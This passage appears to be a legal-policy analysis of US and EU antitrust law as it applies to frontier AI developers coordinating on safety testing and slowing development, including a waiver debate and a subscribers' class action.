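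Limits on training are the least connected to any fault in a product. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies might coordinate on the amount of computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Each of these affects how good a company's next model will be. A Mondaq article on the waiver debate likewise treats discussions of training investment and release timing as legally riskier than warnings about threats.

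Working through an independent body does not remove the antitrust risk. If each company promises SAFA that it will wait because it knows the others are making the same promise, a court can infer an agreement among the companies. Each company can hire embedded evaluators on its own, so this part of Amodei's plan needs no coordination between competitors, as Holland & Knight points out.

### Protections and their gaps

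The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal enforcement of competition law, but states and customers can also sue developers. Customers who win normally receive three times their losses. The available protections differ mainly in which of these lawsuits they stop.

**The 2014 cybersecurity statement.** The Justice Department and the FTC said in April 2014 that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law if they designed the exchange properly. According to Mondaq, the statement covers details such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, and not prices, output or strategic plans. A warning that agents can escape through a gap in internet filtering would fit well, but a conversation about when to release a model would not.

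The statement describes how two agencies intend to use their discretion. Judges may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. Congress gave firmer protection in 2015 with a law that exempts the sharing of certain cyber threat information from antitrust liability. It made the law temporary, so a safety body would need to check that it is still in force before relying on it.

**Business reviews.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The FTC offers a similar service, called an advisory opinion. A favourable answer covers only the plan the company described and the department's present intentions. States and customers can still sue. The process usually takes months, but during the pandemic in 2020 the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

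This would suit SAFA, because its founders could submit the membership contract, testing rules and expulsion procedure before anyone signed. They would also learn from the answer which clauses worry the department most.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge a standards body's work by its effects on competition. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time pays only actual damages if it loses a case, rather than triple damages. The law also covers checking whether products meet a standard.

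To qualify for the Act's protection, a body needs open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures, appeals and decisions by consensus. A club of three developers would probably not qualify. The Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still risk triple damages. It applies to "voluntary consensus standards", and a court might doubt whether a rule enforced by fines is voluntary.

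Companies that do research together can get similar protection for themselves under the related National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act might cover joint work on better safety tests, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a pacing agreement would. Holland & Knight considers these laws only partial protection.

Only an act of Congress can reliably block federal, state and private antitrust lawsuits all at once. Congress could exempt listed activities, as it once did for the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). It could also require a government official to approve each agreement, and give the exemption an expiry date.

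The Defense Production Act already provides one narrow exemption. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies when there may be a direct threat to national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose, and government officials oversee the meetings. The federal government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement on AI cyber threats might qualify, but the president would have to choose to sponsor it.

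Companies can also lobby for legislation together, which antitrust law protects even if the legislation would hurt their competitors. If Congress then required every developer to wait 60 days, the companies that waited would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government did not need to take part in safety talks between companies, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI agreed with the aim, but Sam Altman said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and compared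 this to cooperation among airlines.

The two companies may have had different activities in mind. Talks about test methods probably need no waiver, as Lehane says. But Amodei was asking for help with pacing as well as testing, and an agreement to train more slowly probably would need a waiver.

On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because they want barriers that protect them from challengers. He called this his personal opinion and, the Indian Express notes, did not name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption, which could protect a deal to exclude open models, but less so for a narrow one that covers only specified safety talks and lets outsiders take part.

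Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming two days later. He said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to deal with AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had since approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This is a much larger request than the one in Amodei's essay.

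Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who had held Woodward's job, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

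In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists about AI safety. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance, perhaps through prompt business reviews, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all after the Professional Engineers decision. At least one thought explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance.

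The critics are persuasive about testing and information-sharing, but not about agreements to slow AI development, where companies most need reassurance. Kanter's phrase "legitimate collaboration" leaves open whether an agreed delay is legitimate, and guidance cannot stop a company's customers from suing. Companies would need an exemption from Congress to agree on real limits to training, unless a law imposed those limits directly.

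Existing guidance is limited. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. *The Prompt* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) described the inquiry as still under way in July. No replacement or new federal guidance on AI safety is known to have appeared by early December. The old guidelines would not have helped the leading developers much, because their general safe zone covered only collaborations with no more than 20% of a market and excluded agreements that courts condemn outright.

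### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it the same day. They cite the July statement by AI company employees as earlier evidence. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would be under normal competition. Their central argument, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, applies the Professional Engineers decision to AI and holds that competitors may not "decide among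 themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, nor to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their hardest task will be proving that there was an agreement. Competitors may react similarly to the same event without conspiring, and the four executives endorsed different things. But antitrust law does not require a signed contract. A public proposal and a public acceptance could amount to an agreement if the companies then acted on them, so the companies' internal messages may matter more than their posts.

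The plaintiffs must also show how much they lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less for a year. The loss would be $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million. But nobody can observe how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and the plaintiffs would have to exclude any loss caused by the pauses that OpenAI made after its own security failures.

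SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the dispute to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused the company's request to be separated from the case. That ruling was procedural, and as of early December no ruling was known on whether the companies had broken the law.

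Even a weak lawsuit can affect a safety body's work, because lawyers may advise executives to avoid joint statements or keep safety staff out of meetings with competitors. SAFA should therefore have an antitrust lawyer at its meetings, use a written agenda and record what members discuss.

### Agreements between competitors in the European Union

SAFA's founders all sell in Europe, so European law can apply to an agreement they make in California. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies whose aim or effect is to restrict competition. Its list of examples includes agreements to limit or control "technical development". Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

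The European Commission applied this rule to car makers in 2021. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had developed systems that clean nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and reassured each other that none would try to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler, because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first cartel the Commission had punished that concerned only technical development and not prices or market shares.

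An AI pacing agreement would aim to protect the public, whereas the car makers' deal left the air dirtier. Companies could make that argument under European law, which allows an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept that consumers can benefit from an improvement they share with the rest of society, such as cleaner air. Protection from a catastrophe might count in the same way, which would give safety more weight than American courts do. The companies would still have to prove that their agreement met all four conditions, and an agreement among all the leading developers might not leave enough competition.

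Common standards are easier to justify. Under the same guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, all companies can use it on fair terms and nobody has to follow it. SAFA could meet the first three conditions by opening its committees and publishing its drafts. A binding standard would not meet the fourth, so the founders would have to justify it by its effects. Because the question is new, they could ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, but it would not bind national courts.
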